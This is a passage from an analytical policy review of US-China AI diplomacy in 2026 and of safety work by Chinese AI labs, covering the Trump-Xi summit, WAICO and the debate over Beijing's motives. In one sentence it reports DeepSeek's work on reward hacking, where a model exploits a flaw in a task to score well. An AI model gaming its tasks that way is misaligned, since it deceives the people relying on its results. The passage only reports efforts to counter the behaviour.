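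Before the summit, Semafor reported that analysts thought Beijing was unlikely to agree to significant guardrails. It also cited a New York Times report that Anthropic had refused to give Beijing access to a new model it considered too risky to release. Scott Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment was more hopeful, arguing on the eve of the summit that the administration was right to raise AI and that "this time could be different". The Biden administration had held talks on AI with China in Geneva in 2024, but they produced little.

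Trade took up most of the Trump-Xi summit, according to a TIME report summarized in the Maxwell School's *Yingyi Ma Cited in TIME Article on the Trump-Xi Summit and AI* (2026). The two sides still left with plans for a government dialogue on AI. The Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, then called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States. Tian's *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* (2026) describes this as one of Beijing's clearest statements on AI's place in the relationship. In July, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that the dialogue was "still taking shape".

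By September the subject had moved up the agenda. Asia Times (2026) expected frontier-model risks and intellectual property to lead the talks during Xi's September 24 visit to Washington. In mid-October Concordia AI's AI Safety in China discussed what would come next for the dialogue, so the leaders' meeting had not ended it. It is unclear whether the dialogue has produced any agreed safeguard.

Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators thought the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China signed up 28 partners in Shanghai. The dates fit this explanation poorly, since AI was already on the agenda in May, two months before the signing. Semafor points to growing fears about cybersecurity, which were already present that spring. China's progress may still help explain why AI rose from a side topic in May to the top of the list in September.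 Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced during WAIC, may be another reason. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told DigiChina that it "sparked a firestorm among U.S. policymakers".

The expectation that the United States would be absent was wrong about its talks with China, but it has held up better for the wider institutions the newsletter was referring to. The United States has not joined WAICO, and it can talk privately with Beijing about dangerous models without accepting the UN as the main channel or giving smaller countries a say.

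### Safety work by Chinese companies

Triolo also expected China's leading labs to publish more safety research. Concordia AI found that three of 13 developers gave details of their safety assessments, but there appears to be no later count, so it is unclear whether the share has risen.

There are isolated signs of progress on safety. In October 2026, AI Safety in China covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It also reported on steps to limit the use of Kimi in cyberattacks, and on how DeepSeek deals with reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it properly. DeepSeek's work is notable because the company was missing from the second round of Chinese safety commitments in 2025. But it also had a commercial reason to fix the problem, since an agent that cheats on its tasks is a bad product. ByteDance's safety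 department may or may not publish what it finds.

Outside testing is growing as well. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The assessments could reveal more than companies would choose to release. The results would be relevant to Triolo's forecast only if they were public, named the companies and covered severe risks as well as compliance with Chinese rules.

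The rules put only modest pressure on companies. A 2025 revision of China's Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI without adding any legal requirement, and new guidelines on responding to AI emergencies referred only briefly to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI. In July 2026, Lu still described China's requirements for the underlying models as modest. Triolo was probably right that safety work would increase, but it is too early to say that disclosure has become normal.

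### The argument over Beijing's motives

The newsletter called China's campaign a charm offensive but accepted that many Chinese experts were sincere. Observers in 2026 were still arguing about how sincere the campaign was.

Schaefer argued that China was seeking influence through WAICO. She described it as a bid to compete with the United States on global governance, a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies, and a way of moving developing countries onto Chinese AI. WAICO's design supports her view. Beijing could have put all its effort into the UN bodies it had endorsed, but it founded an organization in Shanghai and accompanied the launch with offers of technology.

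The offer can be useful to countries that accept it even though China is acting in its own interest. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, pointed out that most countries have no frontier AI lab and that their leaders have good reason to fear being left out. She doubted that Beijing would live up to its language about equality and cultural diversity when politics got in the way. Her example was Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters to reduce its dependence on Chinese models. Beijing seems unlikely to support that project.

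Others think China has real concerns about the dangers of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that warns superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, set out hopeful evidence in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Its sources include the Bletchley Declaration, the 2023 Initiative, the 2025 Action Plan and the work of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes. These show that Beijing is willing to endorse statements about AI risk. They are weaker evidence of what it would give up to reduce that risk, since none of the official texts binds China.

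Xi's speech is better evidence of concern. Arcesati noted that Xi referred explicitly to "loss of control". He had raised that danger at a Politburo session in January, in a discussion of future technologies in general, but this was his first known mention of it as a risk of AI. Lu was struck by how prominently Xi placed AI's risks and the need for early warning. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it only in passing.

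Arcesati cautioned that "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested a broad concern with preserving human judgment and power. That concern overlaps only partly with the fears of Western safety researchers, who tend to emphasize superintelligence. Speakers at the sessions Sacks attended in Shanghai discussed more practical questions, including whether AI agents should have legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to disposal.

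Lu offered an explanation that fits both readings. When Chinese models were well behind, Beijing could treat the dangers of the most capable systems as remote. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, those dangers are more immediate for China, and a country that wants to sell its models abroad must also show foreign governments that it takes the dangers seriously. On this account, fear and ambition both lead Chinese officials to give the same speeches, so we cannot judge from more speeches which motive is stronger. Lu left open whether officials would act on what they said.

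Open models are a better test because in their case the two motives conflict. A developer cannot recall an open model that proves dangerous. Schaefer noted that Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open source despite growing safety concerns, which suggests that influence and growth still come first. China has since introduced export controls on AI, but Concordia AI concluded in October that they did not mean the end of open models. In July, when restrictions were only a rumor, Arcesati could not tell whether officials feared unsafe systems or the loss of Chinese know-how. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. If regulators used those powers to hold back a popular open model because it was dangerous, Beijing would be giving up some influence and growth for safety.
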